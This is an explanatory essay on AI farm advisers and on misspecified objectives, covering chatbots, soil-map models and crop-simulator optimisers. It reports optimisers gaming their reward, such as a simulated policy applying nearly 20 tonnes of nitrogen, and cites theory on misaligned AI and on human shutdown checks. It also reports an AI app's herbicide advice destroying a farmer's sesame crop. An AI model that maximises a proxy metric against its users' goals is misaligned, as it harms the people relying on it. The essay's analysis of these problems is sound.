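# When AI farm advice optimises the adviser's metric instead of the farmer's goals

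## How farmers get advice and how AI advisers are built

Agricultural extension is organised advice to farmers from governments, charities, universities or firms. It covers questions such as what to plant and when, how much fertiliser to buy, and what to do about a pest. For most of its history, people gave this advice face to face, or over radio and television. Since the early 2020s, AI systems have given some of it too. An AI adviser is any AI system that tells a farmer what to do, whether a chatbot, a prediction model or an optimiser.

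Every adviser, human or software, works towards some measure of good advice, such as a larger harvest or a satisfied user. That measure may differ from what the farmer wants. The difference matters most for smallholders, who farm a small plot, usually with family labour and partly to feed the household.

### Who gives advice, and who gets it

Almost every country with a sizeable farm sector runs some form of extension, but the arrangements vary a lot (Pethe, 2026, *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*). In the United States, a 1914 law created a public service that links more than 100 universities to agents in or near most counties. Dutch farmers rely largely on private consultants. India has state agents, agricultural universities, call centres and farm science centres. *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) counts 731 farm science centres.

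Most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Pethe puts the ratio at about one to 1,150 in India and about one to 5,000 in Kenya. These ratios are rough. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates for Kenya ranging from one agent per 1,000 farmers to one per 5,000. Even India's ratio leaves little time for personal advice, since an agent who visited five farms a day, 230 days a year, would see each farmer once a year.

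Most farmers see no government agent. In India, agents reach about 10% of farm households, by Pethe's account, and are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. They also reach women and farmers in dry or remote areas less often. About 42% of Indian farm households got technical advice from at least one source in the main season of 2019, which means much of that advice came from someone else. Often that was a neighbour, or a dealer who sells seed, fertiliser and pesticide and whose income depends on what he recommends.

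### From a field trial to a recommendation

Public agents often bring villages a package of practices, a fixed official list of seed, fertiliser and operations for a crop in a region. The fertiliser recommendation usually begins with a trial. Researchers mark out neighbouring plots, give each a different amount of a nutrient, treat them otherwise alike and weigh the harvest. They repeat this at several sites, preferably over several seasons, then fit a curve to the results.

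Ouattara, Serme and colleagues, in *Optimizing Fertilizer Use within an Integrated Soil Fertility Management Framework*, did this for the main food crops of Burkina Faso, using the equation

Y = a − b·cʳ

Here Y is the yield and r is the amount of nutrient applied per hectare. The yield levels off at a, and b is the most the nutrient can add, so a plot with no fertiliser yields a − b. The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the curve flattens. For maize in the wetter south of the country, most of the gain came from the first 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and by 90 kg the yield was close to its maximum.

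Choosing a nitrogen rate from the curve requires a goal, and usually prices. In the Burkina Faso work, urea cost 19,000 CFA francs for a 50 kg bag, or about 826 francs per kilogram of nitrogen, and maize was worth 125 francs a kilogram. At those prices, an extra kilogram of nitrogen pays for itself only if it adds at least 6.6 kg of maize. Agronomists call the point where it stops paying for itself the economically optimal rate. An official who wants the biggest national harvest would choose a higher rate.

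Once officials have settled on a rate, they publish it in a list with the recommended variety, seed rate, spacing, weeding dates and sprays. Extension agents then pass the list on to farmers, in many countries on the fixed timetable of the training-and-visit system.

A rate chosen this way easily becomes a blanket recommendation, meaning one input recommendation for every farm in a large area. In Burkina Faso, for example, researchers began developing fertiliser recommendations in 1974, first for cotton and peanuts grown for sale. The extension service then applied the cotton recommendations to cereals. Researchers did not work out separate recommendations for maize, sorghum and pearl millet in three rainfall zones until the 1980s, with support from a World Bank project.

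In the later trials, in 2014 and 2015, nitrogen raised average yields by very different amounts depending on the crop: 27% for rice, 40% for sorghum, 53% for pearl millet and 181% for maize. Rainfall also varies, from about 485 mm a year at Dori in the north to 1,220 mm at Farakoba in the south. The 1980s recommendations adjusted for rainfall, but Ouattara and colleagues criticise them for ignoring soil type, how much labour a household has and the risk of a bad season. They also say most farmers never heard of the recommendations.

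The alternative is a site-specific recommendation, calculated for a single field from its soil, crop and history. Agronomists have long known how to make one, but a soil test and an expert's time were expensive for each small plot. Reducing that expense is much of the appeal of using software.

### Chatbots that retrieve text and compose an answer

FarmerChat is a chatbot from Digital Green, a non-profit that began in 2008 by helping farmers learn from videos of other farmers. Singh and colleagues, most of them Digital Green staff, describe how the chatbot works.

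The first step is to build a library. The library for dairy farming in Kenya included training manuals, a guide to climate-smart practices, a table of banned products, posters about cattle housing and papers on rural sociology. Software transcribes and translates any videos, splits the documents into passages that each cover a single subject, and turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

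A farmer picks a crop and types or speaks a question in a language such as Swahili or Hindi. One component of the system identifies what the farmer wants to know and which source is likely to help. Another finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and can fetch a weather forecast or market data from outside services. A large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) writes an answer from this material. The farmer gets it as text or a voice note, with suggested follow-up questions.

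Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to base answers on documents that experts have vetted, rather than on what the language model learned about farming in training. This is a sensible precaution, since much of the data that AI models learn from describes industrial farms, a problem that researchers raise in NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026). But the advice then depends heavily on those documents. If the manual gives one fertiliser rate for the whole district, the chatbot has little else to base its advice on, however personal the conversation feels.

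Farmers can rate each answer with a thumbs up or down, or with stars, and Digital Green uses the ratings to decide which content to improve. These ratings are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of what someone wants. They arrive within minutes, while the harvest is months away.

Cost explains much of the enthusiasm. FarmerChat costs 33 rupees per farmer per year, compared with as much as 3,300 for in-person advice, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. To keep costs down, Digital Green fine-tunes small models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024) instead of relying solely on the largest ones. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) also describes a plan for FarmerChat to go beyond advice by comparing local fertiliser prices and helping farmers buy the fertiliser.

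Governments also run chatbots, such as MahaVISTAAR in the western Indian state of Maharashtra. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) explains that MahaVISTAAR translates the farmer's question if necessary, searches material from research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer that names its source.

The national government launched Bharat-VISTAAR in February 2026. Farmers can reach it through an app, a website or a helpline that works on an ordinary phone. It combines weather data, market prices, pest alerts and details of government schemes with the packages of practices of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, according to The Tribune's *Shivraj Chouhan launches AI powered Bharat VISTAAR platform for farmers*. The AI system therefore still draws on the old official list, and its advice inherits whatever goal the officials had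 in mind when they set a rate.

### Models that predict a dose for one field

Virtual Agronomist does a narrower job. It comes from Innovative Solutions for Decision Agriculture (iSDA), a non-profit backed by the Gates Foundation. It starts from a soil map of Africa with a resolution of 30 metres, so a one-hectare field covers about eleven squares of the map.

The map is based on more than 50,000 soil samples, which a project collected and analysed over more than a decade, according to Barista Magazine's *How Virtual Agronomist (VA) is Shaping a New Era of Coffee Production*. A statistical model relates the laboratory results to features that satellites can see, such as vegetation and terrain, and estimates the soil everywhere else. The farmer gets an estimate for her own plot without paying for a test, but it can be wrong for a particular field.

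The system takes the plot's location and the crop as inputs and gets the soil properties from the map. It then produces a site-specific recommendation on nutrients and crop management, which iSDA sends to the farmer over WhatsApp.

A model of this type generally has two parts. The first predicts how the crop on this field will respond to each nutrient, giving a response curve for a single plot, whereas each curve in the Burkina Faso research covered a zone. The second is a rule for choosing a point on the curve, such as the one that reaches a target yield, gives the highest profit per hectare, or earns the best return on a small sum of money. A more accurate soil map improves only the first part.

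A newer example is PaddyMitra, which the International Rice Research Institute launched on WhatsApp in the Indian state of Odisha in September 2025. Its designers looked for the few facts that matter most in setting a dose of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium for rice. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo write in the institute's magazine that these included crop variety, growth stage and agro-climatic zone. About 1,500 farmers took part in the pilot, and the service has since reached 7,500.

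### Optimisers that search for the best plan

An optimiser tries many plans and keeps the one that scores best. A simple version needs no AI in the modern sense. Ouattara and colleagues describe an Excel tool, built with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, that uses the response curves from the trials. The user enters the area of each crop, the expected value of the grain, the price of each fertiliser and the money available. The program looks for the combination with the highest net return.

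In one example, a farmer has one hectare each of seven crops and 200,000 francs to spend. The program puts about half of the fertiliser on upland rice, gives maize 54 kg of urea and leaves pearl millet with none. It predicts a net return of nearly 1.7 million francs. This prediction is an average because the fitted curve doesn't include weather, so it would be the same whether or not the rain stopped in August.

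A crop simulator, such as APSIM or DSSAT, is a program that predicts crop growth from weather, soil and management. It simulates the season one day at a time, tracking the water and nitrogen in the soil and the growth of leaves, roots and grain. Researchers set it up with local soil data, the traits of the crop variety and many years of weather records, then adjust it until it reproduces measured harvests.

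The optimiser uses the simulator to test plans. It proposes a plan, such as a sowing date and two applications of nitrogen. The simulator models the crop's growth and reports the yield and the inputs used. A reward function combines these into a single score, which the optimiser tries to maximise. The optimiser then changes the plan and tries again. It can do this many thousands of times because simulating a season takes a computer very little time.

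Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, can produce a policy instead of a fixed plan. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the state of the field, for example holding back the second dose of nitrogen if the soil is dry.

A very simple reward function for fertiliser would be

reward = (price of grain × yield) − (price of nitrogen × nitrogen applied)

Suppose the optimiser is choosing between 40 and 90 kg of nitrogen for a hectare of maize, at the Burkina Faso prices. Under this formula, it picks 90 only if the extra 50 kg adds more than about 330 kg of grain. Without the second term, only yield counts, and it picks 90 for a single extra kilogram of grain. The simulator, weather and soil are the same in both cases. Neither version of the formula accounts for whether the household has the cash in June.

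Research groups run most of these systems. Smallholders are more likely to get the results indirectly, when an agent or an app gives them a sowing date or a fertiliser rate.

### How many farmers use them

FarmerChat has reached far more farmers than Virtual Agronomist or Bharat-VISTAAR. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports more than 1.6 million farmers and 8 million answers by June 2026, in 16 languages and six countries: India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe. In 2024, Singh and colleagues reported 15,000 farmers and 300,000 queries for FarmerChat.

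The service has grown enormously, but the average has gone from about 20 questions per farmer to about five answers. The two counts may not be comparable. The early Kenyan users also included extension agents and "lead farmers" who each support 15 to 30 others and probably ask more questions. Still, the total number of people the service has ever reached is a poor measure of how many rely on it.

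Virtual Agronomist had advised on over 250,000 plots and covered 17 crops by September 2025, according to the International Fertilizer Association's *Executive Summary of Virtual Agronomist* (2025). An undated World Bank blog post puts the figure at more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. One farmer can have several plots, so the number of farmers is presumably lower.

By July 2026, about five months after its launch, Bharat-VISTAAR had served over 300,000 farmers and handled more than 7.2 million queries, according to the Press Information Bureau. The number of farmers served is equivalent to roughly 0.3% of the 110 million land-owning farmers that India has, as estimated by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank. NITI Aayog also advertises "140M+ farmers connected", which must be the intended audience because it exceeds that estimate.

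The service is still spreading. The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that the state of Telangana agreed in November 2026 to adopt it, with a Telugu website and app to follow within about three weeks and a WhatsApp chatbot within two months. Three months earlier, a minister had told the Indian parliament that the government had not yet comprehensively assessed AI's effects on farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers* (2026).

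## What it means for advice to optimise the wrong thing

An AI adviser can give millions of farmers accurate information and still work towards something they don't want. This is called misspecification, a mismatch between the objective designers give a system and the goals of the person it should serve.

The optimiser that picks 90 kg of nitrogen over 40 kg to gain a single kilogram of maize is a simple case. The simulator may have predicted both harvests perfectly, but the advice is still faulty because the formula for scoring them leaves out the price of nitrogen.

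### Wrong facts, wrong goal or not enough money

Advice can also fail because it is false, or because the farmer can't afford to follow it. Better farming manuals can correct false advice, and a loan can pay for a recommended spray, but neither changes what the adviser maximises.

One way to tell a wrong objective from a wrong or missing fact is to imagine that the adviser knows every relevant fact, including how much cash the farmer has, but keeps the same objective. If the bad advice disappears, the adviser had a fact wrong or missing. If the advice stays the same, and another objective would produce advice that suits the farmer better, the objective is wrong. Sometimes no objective would help, because every treatment that works costs more than the farmer has. The advice is then sound, and the farmer's main problem is lack of money.

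A widely reported case from 2026 at first looks like misspecification. In July, Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, followed an AI app's plan for controlling weeds and pests and sprayed about 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame by drone. By the next day the crop had largely withered, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*. Technicians found that the mixture included fomesafen, a herbicide unsuitable for spraying over sesame. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at 150,000 yuan. One headline gave the area as 150 acres, about six times the real figure. Much of the coverage traces to one Chinese outlet, Litchi News, and nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product Wu used.

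An adviser that knew fomesafen kills sesame would have rejected it whether it was optimising for yield, profit or user satisfaction, so this was a factual error. That fits the explanation from the company's customer service representative, who said the AI had no knowledge base of its own and relied on public information from the internet.

The term "misspecification" is more useful if it covers only the objective an adviser uses to rank recommendations. The way developers train chatbots may also be to blame for bad advice, since it may favour a confident answer over a correct one, but if that counted as misspecification, almost every mistake would.

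Errors like the one in Chuzhou are a problem in their own right. Dong Shameng, who leads a plant protection project at Nanjing Agricultural University, said general-purpose language models often answer such questions inaccurately and sometimes give risky advice on pesticides, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). To address this, his team compiled a specialised collection of more than 2.5 billion tokens (fragments of words) from papers, patents, national standards and field reports. The collection might well have helped Wu, but it would not help a farmer whose adviser knows all about pesticides and ignores what they cost.

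Suppose a farmer photographs her maize, and a chatbot correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats the leaves and ears. It recommends an insecticide that works but costs more than she will have before harvest. Whether this is misspecification depends on what the chatbot would have recommended if it had known her budget. If it would have named the same spray because it ranks treatments by the number of caterpillars they kill, its objective is wrong for her. If it would have switched to treating only the worst plants, its only mistake was not asking about her budget. And if nothing she can afford would save the crop, the advice was sound but unaffordable. The message is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the objective needs changing.

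### Why a missing goal should do any harm

A metric that ignores something might simply leave it alone. The argument that it does damage goes like this:

1. Farmers value several things, including food, cash, free time and safety in a bad year.
2. The adviser's metric leaves some of them out.
3. All of them draw on the same scarce land, labour and money.
4. The adviser pushes its metric hard, and the farmer follows the advice.
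5. So whatever the metric leaves out shrinks, until the farmer is worse off than before.

Each step of this argument can be disputed. For a farmer close to a good market, more maize often serves other goals well enough, because the household can sell some and buy whatever else it wants. An economist might therefore doubt that farmers' many goals matter much in practice. But maize that ripens in October can't pay for fertiliser in June unless someone will lend against it, and the field still needs labour for weeding in July.

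Leaving a goal out is also harmless as long as the metric rises and falls with it. On the Burkina Faso maize curve, yield and profit rise together over the first 40 kg of nitrogen, so an adviser who only cared about yield would serve a profit-minded farmer quite well. Near the top of the curve, the extra grain no longer covers the cost of the extra nitrogen. Real recommendations do end up there. In fertiliser trials in Kenya, the official package raised yields but didn't pay for the average farmer. An optimiser that maximises yield will usually end up in the part of the curve where yield is a poor guide to profit.

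Some good advice uses hardly any scarce resources. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents plan a maize season in southern India through a simulated drought in 2019. One plan moved sowing from mid-June to 15 May so that the crop finished growing before the extreme heat. The yield rose from 7,022 kg per hectare under the official package to 8,825. If a farmer has labour to spare in May, this change requires almost no extra resources. Many smallholders probably have a few improvements like this available, and until they have made them, raising the metric need not conflict with their other goals.

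Advisers also vary a lot in how hard they optimise. A chatbot that repeats the district's fertiliser rate isn't optimising anything. The most serious objection to the whole argument is that the farmer may not follow the advice. That objection is easier to judge with some numbers.

### A household with 100 days of labour

Suppose a household has 100 days of labour in a season. It spends x of them on the maize plot that the adviser scores, and the rest on a vegetable garden, paid work and looking after children. The adviser's yield score is 10√x. The household cares about both parts, so its welfare is

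W = 10√x + 10√(100 − x)

The square roots mean that each extra day on a task adds less than the day before.

| Days on the maize plot | Adviser's score | Value of other work | Household's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 138.4 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 70 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 138.4 |
| 90 | 94.9 | 31.6 | 126.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

If the household starts at 30 days of work on the maize, the adviser is right to suggest more. Welfare rises until the household reaches 50 days, then falls with each day added. At 70 days it is back to its starting level, and at 100 days it is more than a quarter below that level. The adviser's score rises throughout, so its own data don't show when the advice turned bad. A pilot study that covered only the move from 30 to 50 days would correctly report a bigger harvest and a happier family.

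The harm depends on what the other work is worth. If it were worth a fifth of its value in the table, welfare would rise from 71.5 at 30 days to 100 at 100 days, within 2 points of the best the household could do. Advice based on a crude yield metric would then be very good. In this example, 100 days leaves the household worse off than 30 only if the other work is worth more than about 54% of its value in the table.

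### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person who relies on a robot to change the world, where "robot" means any AI agent. The state of the world, s, has L attributes, all of which the person values. Their assumptions are:

- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.
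- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also strictly increases with every attribute. More of anything uses up some of a shared budget.
- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- The robot's score is continuous, depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and strictly increases with each of those.
- The robot keeps changing the state until the score gets as high as it can.

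By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point s*, every attribute k that the score leaves out is at its minimum, so s*ₖ = bₖ. In the labour example, the garden and everything else outside the maize plot end up with no days. If the household still had one day left for the garden, the robot could raise the score by moving part of that day to the maize, so the state would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising, and they add that the end state may not be a bad one. Suppose the household refuses to let other work fall below 40 days, whatever the adviser recommends. Maize work then stops at 60 days, where welfare is 140.7, and the household has gained even though the adviser ignored most of what the household cares about.

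Showing actual harm took a second theorem. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any score that omits it eventually pushes the person below any given level of welfare, however low. The condition is that, whatever level one chooses, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns, as in the labour example, are one way to meet this condition. In that example the loss stops at 38 points, because the value of other work can't fall below zero. The loss could be much larger if the family could lose its land to debt.

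Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score only two of the four. Whichever two they score, total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level.

Putting everything the farmer values into the formula is not enough to solve this problem, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper considers scores that increase with every attribute a person values but trade the attributes off at a different rate than she would. Its result applies when the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, and it depends on the frontier, which is the set of possible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Under enough optimisation, some score of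 this type will drive her welfare to a given level η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to her.

One example is an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its score rises with the number of meals and with customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on both. Even so, one possible score is highest when the restaurant makes as many meals as it can and satisfaction falls to zero.

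The labour example shows roughly how wrong the weights must be before advice does harm. If the adviser counts both kinds of work but multiplies the value of the maize by w, it will recommend 100w²/(1 + w²) days on the maize. With w = 2, that is 80 days and welfare is 134.2, less than the household had before the advice. The advice leaves the household worse off once w exceeds about 1.5, which is not a large error for someone setting the weights without knowing how this family spends its days.

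Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful scores exist. They say they can't tell how likely a designer is to end up with one, because that would require an assumption about where scores come from. Optimising such a score also wastes nothing, because it leads to the frontier, though perhaps to a part that suits someone else.

Designers sometimes deliberately choose weights that benefit someone other than the farmer. *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) describes a program for training AI agents to fertilise simulated winter wheat in the Netherlands. The reward was the extra grain minus β times the fertiliser, by weight. A β of about 1 matched a Dutch farmer's economics, since wheat and fertiliser cost roughly the same per kilogram, but Overweg and colleagues used 10 in their tests because they wanted less pollution. That value may be sensible for people who live downstream,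 but a farmer who followed the advice would give up some income for their benefit. Whether a system is misspecified therefore depends on whom it is supposed to serve.

### What optimisers do in a crop simulator

Both theorems concern the limit of optimisation, which no farm has reached. Crop simulators show what happens short of that limit, because researchers can have an optimiser follow a bad formula without damaging a real field.

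The most extreme result comes from *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which trained policies to fertilise and irrigate maize in DSSAT under 1982 Florida conditions. The reward was yield minus penalties for nitrogen, water and, in one version, leached nitrate, each with an adjustable weight. The baseline was a guide for Florida growers, which called for 360 kg of nitrogen per hectare and yielded 10,772 kg.

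With nitrogen at roughly its real price, the trained policy applied 200 kg and harvested 10,852 kg of maize. When the price was deliberately set to zero, the new policy applied 19,920 kg and harvested 10,865 kg, using almost 100 times as much nitrogen for 13 kg more maize. It could apply at most 160 kg a day, so it must have fertilised on at least 125 days. At normal prices, this plan would lose about $14,000 per hectare. The extra nitrogen barely raised even the score, but the formula had no penalty for applying more.

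Agri-SAGE, from July 2026, shows a milder version of the problem because it maximises grain yield alone. Agents built on a large language model write a plan for the whole season, and APSIM simulates it. The agents can then revise the plan up to four times, using the simulated yield and measures of water and nitrogen stress. Over ten simulated seasons at Mandya, in Karnataka, India, the best of the three methods that Balasubramaniam and colleagues tried averaged 9,262 kg of maize per hectare, 14% more than the 8,110 kg from the official package of practices.

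In the 2019 drought, another of the methods applied five tonnes of manure per hectare and scheduled deep tillage to work it in. This raised the yield by 966 kg, worth about 20,000 rupees at India's support price for 2023–24. The optimiser didn't account for the cost of the manure, carting and tillage. Balasubramaniam and colleagues don't report that cost, and they list costs and profit as future work. Still, a farmer might recognise this as a plan. The agents took their ideas from research papers and local manuals and had only a few attempts, so they optimised the metric far less strongly than the Florida policy did.

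Most of the same researchers changed the objective three months later. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, describe a system that issues new advice every week. A language model reads about the farm and the crop and sets limits on that week's fertiliser and irrigation. A numerical optimiser then tries out plans within those limits in APSIM and keeps the one with the highest reward:

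R = p·Y − (C_F + C_I + C_L) − P

Here p is the price of grain and Y is the yield. C_F, C_I and C_L are the costs of fertiliser, irrigation and labour. P is a set of environmental penalties for waterlogging, excess nitrogen, water that drains below the roots, leached nitrogen and lost soil carbon.

Charan and colleagues tested the optimiser on 11 simulated maize seasons, from 2015 to 2025, at one irrigated and one rainfed site in South Asia. It beat the official package in every season at both sites. Average yield rose by 15.2% at the irrigated site and 22.4% at the rainfed one, and R rose by 17.2% and 22.8%. At the irrigated site, drainage and nitrate leaching fell by about half. These gains are large, and the optimiser's only information about future weather was a deliberately imperfect seven-day forecast. But the researchers used the same simulator to guide the optimiser and to evaluate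 it, and no farmer has grown a crop this way.

The paper calls R "profit", but it isn't quite what a farmer would mean by the word. At the irrigated site, R rose by $1,066 per hectare, in dollars adjusted for local purchasing power. Of that, $228 came from lower environmental penalties. Some of this would eventually reach the farmer as better soil, but she can't spend it. Leaving out the penalties, her income after input costs rises by about $837 per hectare, or 13%. To get this, she has to spend about 65% more on inputs, $470 per hectare instead of $284, and R doesn't account for whether she has the money when she needs to buy them.

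The formula prices labour at 350 rupees per operation, the rural wage for one day. The labour cost is therefore the same for spreading 200 kg of urea as for 50 kg, and the same in the busiest week of the season as when there is nothing to do. The formula has no term for risk, such as the average result in the worst fifth of seasons. Each week the optimiser uses the weather from one similar past year for the rest of the season, and picks the plan that does best in it. Charan and colleagues list a charge for crop failure among their parameters, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

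They also tested the optimiser at the irrigated site without the language model's limits. One version had the same fixed upper limits every week, and the other had none.

| Limits on the optimiser | Yield (kg/ha) | R ($/ha) | Input cost ($/ha) | Environmental penalty ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set weekly by the language model | 7,461 | 7,025 | 470 | 267 |
| Fixed upper limits | 7,615 | 7,200 | 401 | 321 |
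| None | 7,083 | 1,683 | 4,451 | 1,234 |

With no limits, R fell by 76% and was negative in four of the 11 seasons. In 2019 the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare in the week of sowing, with about 6,000 mm of water, and predicted a reward of about $6,421. When Charan and colleagues replayed the season with the real weather, 3,271 kg of nitrate leached and the result was a loss of $2,887.

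They describe this as the optimiser exploiting the simulator, which seems only partly right. The formula for R already subtracted 65 cents for each kilogram of nitrogen, or about $3,900 for the 2019 dose, plus a penalty for leaching. With the usual limits in place, the harvest that year was exactly the same, 6,927 kg, so an optimiser that was good at maximising R wouldn't have chosen this plan. This one had roughly 90 attempts to search a range of doses with no upper limit, and the search seems to have mostly failed. The Florida result is better evidence of an optimiser succeeding at the wrong goal.

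The version with fixed limits scored 2.5% higher than the full system on average, but this difference is small compared with the variation between seasons, so the two are about level. Yet some of its advice was plainly worse. In 2024 it recommended 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which is too little to spread evenly. By the formula, that dose pays for itself, labour included, if it adds 19 kg of grain. Charan and colleagues remark that no farmer would spend a day on it. The formula's labour price is therefore too low, or at least too simple, which makes this a case of misspecification.

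In 2019 the same version applied 190 kg of nitrogen at planting, when seedlings can take up very little. One danger is that ammonia from urea can injure germinating seed nearby. APSIM doesn't model this injury, and better weights in the reward function wouldn't fix that omission.

### Farmers can refuse

No farmer would apply 6,062 kg of nitrogen to a hectare, which would take 13 tonnes of urea, or nearly 300 bags. A farmer who got this advice would dismiss it and do what she did last year.

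A strong reply to the whole argument is that advice only adds to the farmer's options. If she can tell which options are good for her, a badly designed adviser can waste her time but can't make her poorer. She can also follow the advice part of the way. In the labour example, she would raise her 30 days to 50 and ignore the advice to go higher. So misspecified advice does serious damage only where the farmer can't judge her options well.

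Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a similar check. In one version of their model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and can switch the robot off, let it continue or give it a new score. If the robot may waste resources, the only choice with no risk of loss is to switch it off at once, which gains the person nothing. If the robot wastes nothing and the score covers whatever currently matters most to the person relative to the resources it uses, small steps always help. The person can then accept these steps one at a time and change the score when their priorities change.

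This works only if the robot moves slowly compared with how often she checks. A farmer sees the result of a season's advice at harvest, after she has done the work and spent the money. She can usually stop using a chatbot, but she can't give it a new objective.

The farmer may not be able to see the harm, either. Suppose the household in the labour example adds ten days of maize work each year. Moving from 50 to 60 days lowers its welfare by 0.5%, and moving on to 70 lowers it by another 1.6%. But yields also vary with the weather. In the irrigated seasons that Charan and colleagues simulated, the yield under their system ranged from 4,524 to 11,028 kg. No one could pick out a loss of 1 or 2% against that variation, and the maize harvest, which is easy to measure, would be rising on average. Refusal therefore protects farmers well against absurd advice but much less well against advice that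 is slightly wrong every year. It also gives less protection against a plan that does well in four years and badly in the fifth, since a farmer may follow it for years before the bad one comes.

Trust also weakens the check. Wu, the sesame farmer, was sceptical of his app at first. Over more than a year, he came to rely on it completely, according to Chinese reports in the AI Incident Database. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that by then he was using it for his farming schedule and fertiliser as well as pesticides. A year of good answers gave him some reason to believe the next one, although good advice about when to sow is weak evidence that advice about herbicides will be good. If he had sprayed one strip first, he would have seen the problem by the next day, but the drone made it easy to spray the whole field at once.

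Other farmers know when to refuse advice but have little freedom to do so. A lender or subsidy scheme might require them to follow the advice to get the money. A farmer with no other source of advice has nothing to compare it with. Long reliance on an app could also erode a farmer's ability to judge its advice.

Even when the check works, it can lead farmers to reject useful advice. A household at 30 days that dismisses its adviser because it has heard of others recommending 100 never gets the benefit of moving to 50. Much also depends on how the adviser's designers respond when farmers ignore a recommendation. They can treat it as information about what farmers want, or they can record it as low adoption and work on making the advice more persuasive.

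## Where an adviser's metric comes from

Extension services had to decide what to record about their advice long before chatbots existed. Ideally, a ministry would record how much better off the advice made each farmer, but this is very hard to find out because weather, prices and credit also affect how a farm does. For example, Gautam (2000), in *Agricultural Extension*, reports that growth in Kenya's maize yields slowed from 6.3% a year before 1982, when the country adopted a new extension system, to 5% afterwards. Once Gautam allowed for rainfall, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the slowdown doesn't by itself show that the new system failed.

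*Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004) argues that agencies record things that are easier to count, like money spent and staff employed, because they can't trace results to advice. Farmers can judge the quality of advice better than anyone, but in most public systems they have no way to hold an agent to account.

### Visits that a supervisor could check

From 1975 until the 1990s, the World Bank promoted a system called training and visit. Anderson and Feder say it did so in more than 70 countries, while *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* puts the number at over 50.

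Every two weeks, specialists trained the agents in a few messages. Each agent visited the villages on a fixed timetable and gave the messages to selected "contact farmers", who had to pass them on to their neighbours. Agents reported up a single chain of command and did almost nothing except deliver information. They got better pay and transport, and the system cost 25 to 40% more than the ones it replaced.

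This was meant to fix a real problem. Under the older systems, agents also collected statistics, handled loan paperwork and sometimes promoted inputs for a commission, and their managers often couldn't tell how much advice they gave. With a timetable and a list of contact farmers, a supervisor could check whether an agent had turned up, but it was still hard to check whether the agent had said anything useful. In time the agents ran short of new messages, farmers lost interest in such frequent visits, and the timetable broke down.

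Kenya is perhaps the most closely studied case. The World Bank supported the system there from 1982 to 1998. Researchers wrote the messages and agents delivered them. Farmers couldn't choose the topics, and Gautam writes that there was "no pretense of involving farmers". In 1997, interviewers returned to households surveyed in 1982 and 1990. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), which summarises the evaluation, reports that 2% of farmers regularly met an agent at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. The plan had been for 20 to 30%. When the money for field work ran out for most of 1996, 60% of contact farmers didn't notice any change.

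The evaluation found no significant effect on productivity. An earlier study had estimated very high returns in Kenya, but *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya* questioned that estimate after re-examining the 1990 household data behind it. In Haryana, India, yields rose in the first three years, while a study in Pakistan found no significant effect over a longer period.

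Some of the Kenyan evidence suggests that counting visits is partly to blame, because an agent could have a perfect attendance record without giving farmers the help they wanted. Farmers wanted help with complex practices, but agents mostly gave them simple messages, especially about maize. Poorer farmers asked for cheaper methods and advice on marketing, while agents spent their time with better-off farmers who could afford the recommended technology.

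But the survey also found that, even for the most complex practice, over 80% of the farmers who knew about it had adopted it. Farmers who had a use for a practice were probably more likely to hear about it and remember it, so the advice wouldn't necessarily have suited everyone else. Still, many Kenyan farmers seem to have needed more of the advice that already existed, and a service that had made its planned visits might have helped them.

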